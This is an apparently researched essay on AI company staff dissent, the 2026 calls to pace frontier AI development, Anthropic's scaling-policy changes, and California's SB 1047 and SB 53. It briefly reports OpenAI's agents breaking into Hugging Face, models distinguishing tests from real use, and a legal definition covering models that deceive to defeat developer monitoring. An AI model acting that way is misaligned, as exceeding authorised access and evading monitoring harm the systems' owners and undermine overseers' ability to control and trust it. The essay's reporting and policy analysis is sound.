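Protection for people who criticise their employers has become stronger since 2020, at least as an expectation. OpenAI abandoned its exit terms, California passed a law that covers some whistleblowers at AI companies, and Hubinger could tell the public that his employer's technology might kill everyone. OpenAI also insisted in October that it had not fired anybody for speaking out, which is evidence of the norm by Finnemore and Sikkink's test. But the terms on which Sofia Liguori left Google DeepMind that same month show that the protection is uneven.

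Contact with outside evaluators has become common enough for a company to cite it to Congress. The October dispute shows that there is still little agreement about who may talk to evaluators, what they may discuss, and who decides when an employee has said too much. For now, the company being evaluated makes that last decision.

The norm of open publication has weakened. Researchers from Google in 2020 and OpenAI in 2024 and 2025 complained that communications or policy staff were gaining influence over research. These researchers worked on different subjects and had no obvious reason to coordinate their stories. Commercial secrecy has grown over the same years, so the reluctance to publish bad news may be part of a general reluctance to publish anything.

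It is harder to say whether open disagreement has declined. The three dismissed researchers feared that it would, but they had reason to see their own case as a turning point. In November more than two dozen people described internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI to Axios. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI: The Labs ‘Live in the Future’, and Fear It* that many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their most capable models, and some questioned whether to train new ones at all. Staff were certainly still arguing, but the number who spoke to a reporter anonymously suggests that they trusted their colleagues more than their employers.

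### The cases nobody hears about

All these cases became public because something went wrong. If a researcher objects to a launch and her manager postpones it, neither has much reason to call a newspaper. An outsider who knows of ten quarrels at a company can't tell whether they came from 20 objections or 2,000, and the company's record would be very bad in the first case and fairly good in the second. The public cases can also make a company look better than it is. Confidentiality agreements can hide the worst disputes, a person who needs a work visa may not start one, and nobody counts any studies that researchers don't propose because they expect a refusal.

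The people involved are also unusual. Gebru, Sutskever and Brundage were well known before they left and could expect to find other work or raise money. A junior engineer with a mortgage might respond differently to the same pressure, and most AI company staff never face questions about extinction or censorship in their work. The small British survey that Belfield used provides the closest thing to a rate, but the figure is old and does not show how managers responded to the people who left.

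Companies could report each year, without naming anybody, how many papers their reviewers had delayed, changed or blocked and for what kinds of reasons, how many safety concerns staff had raised, and how many of those concerns had altered a decision. An outside body could interview departing employees, including those who leave quietly for better pay. Until someone collects this information, the public cases are good evidence of how a company acts when a dispute escalates, but poor evidence of how it ordinarily treats a worried employee.

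## Why did AI company staff ask governments for a way to slow down?

Most of the researchers who had spoken out since 2020 were in dispute with their employers. But on 28 July 2026, 1,134 people at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other AI companies made a public request that many of their managers supported. In *Pacing the Frontier*, they asked the US government to support "an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Pacing means limiting the speed of development without stopping it. The signers wanted to be sure that someone could slow development down, but as Stan (2026) points out in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, they did not ask anyone to do so yet.

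The statement's page soon showed 1,171 signatures, and *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) gave a higher total on the afternoon of 29 July. The signers included the chief scientists Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Shengjia Zhao of Meta AI and John Schulman of Thinking Machines, and Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan. Dario Amodei also signed, as did Boaz Barak, who had warned academics in 2025 against claiming authority over political decisions.

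OpenAI and Anthropic officially endorsed the request. Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Meta declined to comment. Because their employers supported the request, staff at OpenAI and Anthropic needed less courage to sign it than Google staff had needed to oppose a military contract, and the signatures aren't evidence that staff could overrule their managers. The signatures do show that the worry had spread well beyond safety teams to the people who ran the research.

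### Why the signers did not simply slow down

The signers' argument starts with a forecast that AI will soon do most of the work of AI research. Anthropic had published some evidence for this in June. According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic's model Claude was contributing more than 80 percent of the company's new code, and engineers were adding eight times as much code a day as two years earlier. In a March survey of 130 employees, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with AI as without it. These figures suggest that people were doing less and less of the routine work themselves. They don't measure research progress, since a longer program may be no better than a short one and people are poor judges of their own productivity.

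If each model helps build the next, new models will arrive faster. Checking them will not speed up as much, because some checks depend on people or on the physical world. In February, for example, Anthropic (2026) described how it had tried to find out whether its models made biological weapons easier to produce. Quick tests could not settle the question, so the company supported a long laboratory trial, but more powerful models become available before such studies finish. The signers of the July statement feared that development would accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems".

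A worried company could slow down by itself, but the signers wrote that every company and country was under intense competitive pressure not to. Anthropic's June report, which Fudan University summarises, had said that a lone pause would achieve much less than a joint one because the company that paused would fall behind its competitors. It proposed that well-funded laboratories in several countries stop together, provided each could verify what the others were doing. The July signers did not say which tools they had in mind for this. Later proposals include outside evaluators working inside each company, limits on the computing power that companies may use for AI research, and a compulsory wait before a new model can be used to help build its successor.

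A week before the statement, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. OpenAI paused its own training for a time, and the incident no doubt persuaded some people to sign, but it is unlikely to have prompted the request. Anthropic had called for a coordinated pause mechanism on 4 June, almost seven weeks before the disclosure, and the statement is about automated research.

Signers also left 76 personal comments, which varied widely. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the race to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and wrote that people must coordinate to survive. Laura Weidinger of Google argued more calmly that anyone introducing a technology as important as electricity should be deliberate about it. Matthew Rahtz, also at Google, had spent three years evaluating what AI models can do, and the recent pace still shocked him. Schulman signed to help create common knowledge that companies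 might need to coordinate, much as the organisers of the 2023 extinction statement had hoped to create common knowledge of experts' fears. He also wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms themselves, without waiting for the government.

### Would each company slow if the other did?

Axios called the situation a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by racing whatever the other side does. The companies may be in a more hopeful position than that. Suppose two of them each decide whether to slow down, and each scores the possible results as follows, counting safety as well as profit:

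| | The other company slows | The other company races |
|---|---|---|
| This company slows | 8 | 0 |
| This company races | 6 | 3 |

The scores are invented. If the other company slows, this one scores 8 by slowing and 6 by racing, because slowing lets it keep its place in the market and face less danger. If the other company races, this one scores 3 by racing and 0 by slowing. So each company would slow only if the other did. Both would do best if both slowed, but they may end up racing because neither trusts the other. One of Katja Grace's games from 2022 had the same structure.

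The table also shows how much trust the companies need. If the other company slows with probability *p*, slowing is worth 8*p* on average, while racing is worth 6*p* + 3(1 − *p*), or 3 + 3*p*. Slowing is better only if *p* is above 0.6. If each company sees a 50 percent chance that the other will slow, both will race, although each would prefer that both slow.

Verification could change that. If evaluators inside both companies reported what they saw, each company might become 90 percent confident that the other would cooperate, well above the threshold. The evaluators would also catch cheating early, so the honest company could resume work before it had lost much. If its result in that case were 2 instead of 0, slowing would be worthwhile with only a one-in-three chance that the other company would cooperate.

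But suppose that racing alone is worth 10, perhaps because the winner expects to dominate the market. The game is then a true prisoner's dilemma, and a company would race even if it were certain that the other had slowed. Monitoring would help only if it caught cheating quickly enough to make it unprofitable. A fine of 4 for racing would reduce the payoff for racing alone from 10 to 6 and the payoff when both race from 3 to −1, so each company would do better to slow whatever the other did. Companies can't fine one another, which is a good reason to involve governments.

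An agreement to slow down is harder to sustain with more competitors if any one of them can ruin it. If a company has five rivals, and each independently has a 90 percent chance of keeping its word, the chance that all five will is only 59 percent, just below the 60 percent threshold. Some of the rivals are in China, where American evaluators have no access, and many American companies and officials fear that slowing down would give China the lead.

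Which of these games the companies are playing depends largely on how dangerous their leaders think racing is. Executives who see little danger will give a high score to racing alone, unlike those who fear losing control of AI. Researchers can therefore make an agreement possible by persuading executives that the danger is real, even if nobody's commercial interests change.

### A prohibition and a request for tools

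Nine months before *Pacing the Frontier*, the Future of Life Institute organised a far more demanding appeal. Its Statement on Superintelligence, released on 22 October 2025, called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities. According to the Center for AI Safety, the prohibition was to last until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build superintelligence safely and keep control of it, and until the public strongly supported going ahead. More than 50,000 people signed, and the Future of Life Institute later counted almost 65,000.

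Under the 2025 proposal, developers would have to stop until they had both scientific consensus and public support. The staff who signed in 2026 left companies free to continue until somebody decided to use the new tools. According to The Daily Beast, Stuart Russell thought the 2025 proposal was not a ban "in the usual sense", since it simply required adequate safety measures. That fairly describes the scientific consensus condition, but the public support condition is stricter, because the public might reject a system that every scientist considered safe.

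The two appeals also differ in what a regulator would have to observe. An official enforcing the prohibition would have to judge whether a project would produce superintelligence, which nobody can be sure of in advance. Pacing is about how companies do their research, so an evaluator could check, for instance, whether a company was using its newest model to train the next one.

Company leaders understandably preferred the later request, since a firm whose business is building more capable models can support a tool that it may never have to use. The Future of Life Institute listed researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta among the 2025 signers, but the AI executives it named came from other companies. The two positions are still compatible, and enforcing a prohibition would require much of the same verification.

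### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic had once committed to pause development without waiting for anyone else. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, required a pause if Anthropic could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic dropped that commitment in the third version, which took effect on 24 February 2026.

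Anthropic published its reasons the same day. It had often been unable to tell whether a model had crossed one of the policy's thresholds, which made it hard to convince others to act. American politics had turned against regulation. A single company might also find the strictest safeguards impossible, since RAND had judged that the highest standard of security, against the most capable state hackers, was "currently not possible". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) described a collective action problem in which careful developers pause and "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Semafor reported that one executive had told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

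The remaining commitments depend on competitors, like the choices in the table. Anthropic says it will delay development as needed if it has clear evidence of a significant lead. It also says it will delay to match its competitors' precautions if it has strong evidence that all of them can make a good case that they have contained catastrophic risk. Neither promise applies in a close race with one careless competitor. A company can rarely get strong evidence about what happens inside a rival, so the promise to match competitors would rarely take effect without verification.

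Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word, and that some concluded no company's safety commitments were worth anything. The argument about collective action is sound, but it was just as sound in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise. Anthropic says it had hoped governments would be ready to coordinate by the time the promise became very hard to keep. That explanation is honest, but governments were not ready in time, so outsiders should expect companies to keep voluntary commitments only while doing so is not too difficult. Anthropic revised the policy three more times by the end of May.

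The original promise still had some effect. Anthropic says the promise led it to develop better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months. Companies could add such safeguards at a reasonable cost while continuing to compete, and none had to find out what it would lose by actually pausing.

### What Amodei changed his mind about

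In January, Amodei argued in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI was "fundamentally untenable", because authoritarian countries would keep going if democratic ones held back. By September, he was arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must slow down. His reasons were that AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer, and that the July incident had convinced him that a more capable group of agents with the same faults could do catastrophic damage, perhaps within 6 to 12 months. Both developments came after the January essay, so they may well be why he changed his mind.

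He still thought that the idea of pausing in 2023 had "made little sense". The models of that time could not deceive anyone effectively or act coherently on their own, and he compared studying their alignment to studying bacteria to learn about human psychology. This is a reasonable point about laboratory research, but the plan he later proposed also relies on outside evaluators and agreements between governments. Officials could have started on those in 2023 without a more capable model.

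Amodei proposed three steps. First, each frontier AI company would give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees, so that the evaluators could check whether the company kept its safety commitments. He compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed to this step at once. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Some forms of agreement would need government support for legal reasons, presumably because competition law restricts deals between rivals. Third, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, to the extent that they could verify it.

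Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably within days, as Karpf noted, and Demis Hassabis also backed the call. Hassabis had already proposed an international standards body for new models, which Altman, Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella endorsed, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026). Pachocki went further than most executives. He wrote, as quoted in Sloan's *Pacing consensus* (2026), that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until companies agreed on shared safety standards. If he is right that companies can slow down voluntarily, competition constrains them less than the July statement implied.

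On 30 November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on self-improvement, and pacing. Under the speed limit, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation. The government could also block a dangerous model, even one that a company used only internally. Amodei still opposed a general pause, which he considered infeasible and undesirable.

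### Six weeks or three days?

Amodei announced some voluntary measures in the same essay. Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its alignment and the security of its weights. He wrote that no incident had prompted the delay (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). As an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

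The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modeled the effect of these measures. It estimated that the six-week delay postponed dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) thought this was a slight underestimate. Anthropic had postponed a training run but not its research, so work on improving the next model could continue.

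A 14-day wait did more in the model, if Anthropic kept to it throughout the period of rapid acceleration. It delayed the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. A compulsory wait of 60 to 90 days for everyone delayed the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These are medians of very wide ranges, from a model of something that has never happened, so the comparison between measures is more useful than the number of days.

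Amodei and Lifland can both be right about the six weeks, because a delay can be expensive for the company that makes it and still matter little to the world. The signers of the July statement had made the same point about acting alone. The forecast also leaves out the purpose of the delay. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its weights much harder to steal, that will help even if dangerous capabilities arrive almost as soon as they would have without the delay.

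### Capture, or too little restraint?

Critics of the July statement quickly raised concerns about regulatory capture and naivety about China, and found it odd that an industry would ask Washington to halt work it could halt itself, according to The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026). David Sacks, an investor and President Trump's former "AI czar", also argued that the companies could act on their own. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports that in September he told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without asking for anything in return. He thought that product liability, which lets injured people sue, would discipline developers better than government approval would. He also told CBS News, in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, that the fears were "becoming a panic". Axios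 reported in December that he had called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture".

Sacks was right that the companies could do more by themselves, as Anthropic's delay two months later showed. But liability is a poor substitute for coordination. A court can order compensation only after the damage is done, and no company could pay for a catastrophe on the scale that Amodei described. A careful company would also fall behind a rival willing to bet that it would never be sued.

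The evidence on regulatory capture is mixed. The November plan would bind Anthropic, and the company's own policy recommends sparing smaller developers from unnecessary burdens, which a firm trying to hurt small competitors would not want. But limiting every company's speed also tends to preserve their ranking, and Anthropic was in the lead. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would not require developers to sacrifice "commercial advantage". Anthropic's proposals for legislation have also caused suspicion. Its draft bill, which leaked in the autumn, would have overridden so much state law that Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, did not think it clearly better than no bill. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI*, shared some of Sacks's distrust of the companies but wanted more regulation, written by someone other than them.

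Lifland objected that Amodei asked for too little. He thought it would take many years of slower development to make the risk very small. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so the slowdown would have to be international. He wanted the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, to buy time and to show China that it was serious, and then to negotiate. If China refused, America should resume as slowly as it could without losing. Amodei put much more trust in a domestic slowdown and believed that "even an extra year or two" of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. They mainly disagree about how hard alignment is, and neither can settle that by pointing to the competition between companies.

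The harshest attack came on 18 November, the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public. *The MisAnthropic Statement*, organised by the Center for AI Safety, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". It said Anthropic warned against AI that improves itself while racing to build it first, and used "safety branding" to attract investors and staff. It also complained that Anthropic had dropped its unilateral commitments to pause and had lobbied to weaken safety bills (Constantin, 2026, *‘Not a safe AI company’*). By 24 November, the share sale had raised more than $81 billion. The organisers had counted more than 1,000 signatures by the same date (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #86*).

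The signers agreed on very little else. They included the founder of PauseAI, which campaigns to stop frontier development, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to accelerate it. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the AAAI, and Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face also signed. No single change at Anthropic could satisfy all of them, and the statement contains no specific request for one. But the range of signers makes it hard to dismiss the criticism as one faction's complaint.

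The complaint about the pause commitments is largely accurate. The signers' claim that Anthropic weakened its pledges "quietly" is unfair, because the company published a long explanation on the day of the change. Anthropic hardly denies their main charge, that it races towards the thing it warns about. Amodei argues in its defence that a careful company at the front can raise the others' standards, which he calls a race to the top. He asks recruits who joined because of a responsible practice at Anthropic to tell the companies they turned down why, and he says those companies soon take an interest in the practice.

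Setting an example probably works for practices that are easy to copy, such as publishing risk reports. Delaying a training run is expensive, and a competitor can profit from Anthropic's delay by carrying on as before. Amodei also admits that the strategy works best for the leading company, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field. If a rival now postponed its next model and cited Anthropic's example, that would be good evidence for his theory.

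## Did researchers' statements change law and public policy?

In 2026, the staff asked a government for a way to slow AI down. Governments had been quoting AI researchers for a decade by then, but that is weak evidence of influence, because a minister who has already decided on a policy will look for an expert who agrees.

### A consensus of commenters, 2016

In June 2016 the White House science office asked the public for advice about AI and received 161 responses. In October the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) reported a "general consensus" among the commenters that broad regulation of AI research or practice would be inadvisable at that time. The commenters wanted agencies to adapt existing rules, such as those for motor vehicles. The Council similarly advised officials to start by asking whether existing regulation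 already dealt with a risk.

The Council did not count how many of the 161 respondents took this view. Its footnote cites a summary by Ed Felten and Terah Lyons, who were also co-chair and executive secretary of the subcommittee that developed the report. They presumably read the responses and may well have described them fairly. But the respondents were self-selected, and not all were researchers. MIRI, a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, collected excerpts from the responses in *White House submissions and report on AI safety*, including comments from Boeing and the US Chamber of Commerce.

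The AAAI's comment only partly fits the consensus. Stephen Smith wrote on its behalf that most AI researchers were sceptical about superintelligence, and that false perceptions of a threat should not curtail research. He also wanted the government to consider whether some settings needed limits on the speed and scale of automated decisions, so that people could oversee them.

Experts probably had more influence on the Council's forecast. The Council agreed with "the private-sector expert community" that general AI was at least decades away, and concluded that fears of superintelligence should have little effect on current policy. When officials asked how the government could tell that general AI was getting close, researchers suggested three milestones: a robot that could do the full range of housework, a single method that worked across many kinds of problem, and learning that transferred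 from one task to another. Language models have since made much progress towards the second and third. However, no policy required anyone to act when a milestone was reached.

### From warnings to institutes, 2023

In March 2023 the British government kept to its 2016 position and proposed in a white paper to leave AI to existing regulators. In November it hosted a summit on catastrophic risks. Between the white paper and the summit, politicians quoted the extinction statement of 30 May several times. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, referred to it in June, and Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, read it to the European Parliament in September. Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, quoted it a week before the summit, and added that people did not need to lose sleep over the risk.

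British policy had begun to change before the statement came out. In April, Sunak's government had announced £100 million for a taskforce on advanced models. On 24 May, six days before the statement, Sunak met Altman, Hassabis and Amodei, and the official account of the meeting mentioned "existential threats". The statement could have influenced his decision to hold the summit, which he announced on 7 June. But so could the earlier private conversations with the same people, the pause letter and the release of ChatGPT. Sunak also wanted a field in which Britain could lead the world.

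Events in the United States followed a similar order. The White House summoned the heads of four AI companies on 4 May. On 21 July seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, promised to test models before release with outside help, protect model weights from theft and develop ways of marking AI-generated content. They faced no penalty for breaking these promises. In October, President Biden's executive order required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. Biden had heard from scientists, but his deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, said that a *Mission: Impossible* film about a rogue AI had given the president more to worry about.

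At the summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November, 28 countries, including China and the United States, and the European Union signed a declaration. It mentions a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and problems of control "relating to alignment with human intent". Diplomats do not usually talk about alignment. The phrase comes from a fairly small group of researchers, so its use is better evidence of their influence than the existence of the declaration. However, the declaration created no binding rules.

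Britain and the United States also founded AI safety institutes to test models. Bengio had joined the advisory board of the British institute's predecessor, a government taskforce, and Paul Christiano, who had led alignment research at OpenAI, became head of safety at the American institute in 2024. In Weir's history of Keynesian economics, policy changed after the economists entered government. Politicians decided to create the AI safety institutes before most of the experts joined, so any influence the experts had from inside government would have to come later.

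### SB 1047

California offers a better test, because eminent researchers lobbied on both sides of SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. The bill would have applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety protocol before training such a model, be able to shut it down, and assess before release whether it could cause mass casualties or comparable damage. The bill would have prohibited them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. Outside auditors would have checked compliance, and a new Board of Frontier Models would have overseen the rules. The attorney general could have held developers liable if a model they directly controlled caused harm or imminently threatened public safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom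 vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

The political arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had organised the extinction statement, was one of the bill's sponsors. The statement had proposed no remedy, and its signers disagreed about the bill. Hinton, Bengio and Russell supported it and, with the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig, called it the bare minimum for effective regulation. Altman and Hassabis had also signed the statement, but OpenAI and Google opposed the bill. Anthropic asked for changes, got some of them, and then judged that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

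Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, whose ImageNet dataset of labelled pictures had helped start the deep-learning boom, led the academic opposition. She argued that the bill would hold developers responsible for what other people did with their models, and that the shutdown rule would deter companies from releasing the open models on which university researchers depend. The second objection was partly out of date, because the final rule covered only models under the developer's control, but a company worried about liability might still have withheld its weights. Ng and LeCun also opposed the bill, for much the same reasons they had given in 2023.

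After the bill passed, more than 100 current and former employees of frontier AI companies urged Governor Gavin Newsom to sign it. They wrote that companies could feasibly test their most powerful models for severe harms. Staff at OpenAI, Google and Meta were publicly contradicting their employers, which by Jacobs's test is good evidence that they were sincere.

Each side suspected the other's motives, though motives don't show whether the bill was good. Li had just founded an AI company with money from investors who opposed the bill, and LeCun worked for Meta. Dan Hendrycks, who ran the Center for AI Safety, had a stake in a company that tested AI systems, and gave it up after critics said he would profit. Russell and Bengio had less to gain.

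According to the encyclopedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, the Assembly passed the bill by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the US House of Representatives, had publicly opposed it and cited Li. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024.

### The governor's reasons

Newsom's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) named no researcher. He noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill did not take into account whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, and so applied strict standards to even basic functions. He thought any law should rest on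 an empirical analysis of where AI was heading.

Newsom's point about settings is also the AI100 panel's argument for regulating by sector. His point about smaller models would justify a wider law, which hardly any opponent of the bill wanted. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe, and disagreed with those who saw no problem to solve. He therefore accepted much of Bengio's view of the problem but rejected the bill as the solution. One of his reasons for not signing it was that the US AI Safety Institute, which the worried researchers who backed the bill had welcomed, was already developing guidance on national security risks.

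In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, Mowshowitz replied that the bill mostly required developers to have a safety policy, publish it and follow it. Newsom signed a law with similar requirements exactly a year after the veto.

### What survived in SB 53

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts to propose a framework, and chose Li as one of its leaders. It published its final report in June 2025. Wiener had already introduced a new bill, SB 53, that January, and he rewrote it to follow the group's recommendations. The legislature's findings in the enacted text, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, credit the group by name. The two bills compare as follows:

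| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train | Over 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only for companies with revenue above $500 million |
| Safety plan | Write before training and follow | Publish and follow |
| Release | Prohibited if the risk is unreasonable | Allowed, with a published summary of risk assessments |
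| Ability to shut down | Required | Not required |
| Outside audits | Required | Not required, but the plan must cover the use of outside assessors |
| Serious incidents | Report within 72 hours | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes |

The new law also forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk and requires large developers to regularly send the state a summary of the dangers of models they use only internally. A company can still release a model that appears dangerous in its own tests, but it can't lawfully make misleading statements about the results.

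This undermines two of Newsom's reasons for the veto. SB 53 uses the same computing threshold, exempts small companies from more of its duties than SB 1047 did, and takes no more account of where a system is used. If those objections had been decisive, he should have vetoed SB 53 too. A crude threshold matters less when the main duty is to publish something, but the larger difference is that SB 53 demands less of companies, without SB 1047's audits, shutdown rules or ban on risky releases. The votes also suggest the legislature had not changed its mind. The Senate passed SB 53 by 29 to 8, almost the same margin as for SB 1047 the year before, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*.

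The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's July analysis, *SB 53* (2025), recommended annual outside audits from 2030 and a revenue threshold of $100 million. The final law dropped the audits and raised the threshold to $500 million. The analysis lists business groups among the opponents, and they are the most likely source of pressure for those changes, though it does not record who asked for them.

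The 2024 "Right to Warn" letter probably strengthened the case for the whistleblower rules in California's SB 53 without being their origin, since SB 1047 had contained whistleblower protection too. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that California's general law protects employees who report a violation of the law, but not those who report a serious danger that breaks no law. The letter's signers had complained of this gap. SB 53 partly closes it for staff who tell a regulator or their employer about a catastrophic danger, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel for reports.

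Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, welcomed the law's secure channel but thought its whistleblower protections fell short. The July draft covered contractors, who often do safety testing, but the final version covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents. Jacob Coxon, who trained models, would probably not have qualified. The law also doesn't protect people who talk to a journalist or an outside evaluator such as METR, which was the issue in OpenAI's dispute with Korbak.

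Both groups of researchers could claim some credit. Li's side won the veto, and she helped write the advice behind the replacement. Bengio's side got a statute on catastrophic risk, which Ng and LeCun had never wanted. The statute's definition of a critical incident includes a model using deception to defeat its developer's monitoring in a way that shows increased catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke it. The exception for tests suggests that the drafters had followed research on deceptive AI. The legislature also found that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily. The statute turned this practice, which safety researchers had promoted, into a legal duty that those companies could meet at little extra cost.

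### A report that recommends nothing

On the first page of its analysis, the Assembly committee quoted Bengio from the *International AI Safety Report*, which he chairs, rather than from his campaigning for SB 1047. The *International AI Safety Report* warns there that acting early on limited evidence may turn out to be unnecessary, while waiting for stronger evidence "could leave society unprepared", but does not say in that passage which mistake is worse. The committee used the passage to support a law, but an opponent could have cited the first half against it.

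The governments at the Bletchley summit commissioned the International AI Safety Report. An interim version appeared in May 2024, the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated its advisory panel. The report summarises what researchers know about the abilities and risks of general-purpose AI and how to manage those risks, but it does not recommend policies. The second edition found that models had become better at telling a test from real use, which makes tests before release less reliable. A legislator could take this as a reason for stricter testing, for monitoring after release, or for not relying on tests at all.

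This work mostly fits Pielke's role of science arbiter, and Bengio does it alongside his own campaigning. Critics can fairly ask whether a chairman who wants superintelligence prohibited will describe the evidence neutrally. The report's many contributors and lack of recommendations partly address this concern. Even so, choosing to report on the risks of general-purpose AI keeps those risks on governments' agendas.

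The United Nations General Assembly created a similar body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025. Its annual reports are meant to be relevant to policy without prescribing it. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change is an obvious precedent, and Bommasani drew the same comparison for NeurIPS. The General Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members, including Bengio, in February 2026, with only the United States and Paraguay voting against. The United States had also declined to back the second edition of the safety report.

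### Washington changes course

President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025. Three weeks later Vice-President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. The United States and Britain both refused to sign the summit's declaration. In June the Trump administration renamed the American AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Britain had already renamed its equivalent the AI Security Institute.

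The election explains the reversal much better than any change in researchers' views. The new administration had promised to remove restrictions on AI, and thought those restrictions would help China. Hinton and Bengio were warning as loudly as before, and the surveys give no sign that their colleagues had lost interest in safety.

In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, although several large technology companies had wanted the ban. If the ban had passed, SB 53 might never have taken effect. Researchers can't claim much of the credit, because the campaign against the ban relied on state governors, child-safety groups and musicians worried about AI imitating them.

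### The Manchester Compact

Britain moved the other way in 2026. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that humans had to remain in control of AI. He proposed a "Manchester Compact", which he hopes to agree during Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four "guardrails":

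- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
- The public can be confident that AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham was unusually explicit about where this came from, reading aloud parts of a letter the AI Security Institute (2026) had sent him the day before. The institute stressed its uncertainty but believed that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". It also warned that current safety methods had "significant limitations", as The Straits Times reported in *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Burnham credited Sunak with founding the institute, according to the transcript Byrne (2026) published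 in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*. This is the delayed influence that Haas describes. A Conservative government gave experts a permanent place to work in 2023, and three years later they were briefing a Labour prime minister.

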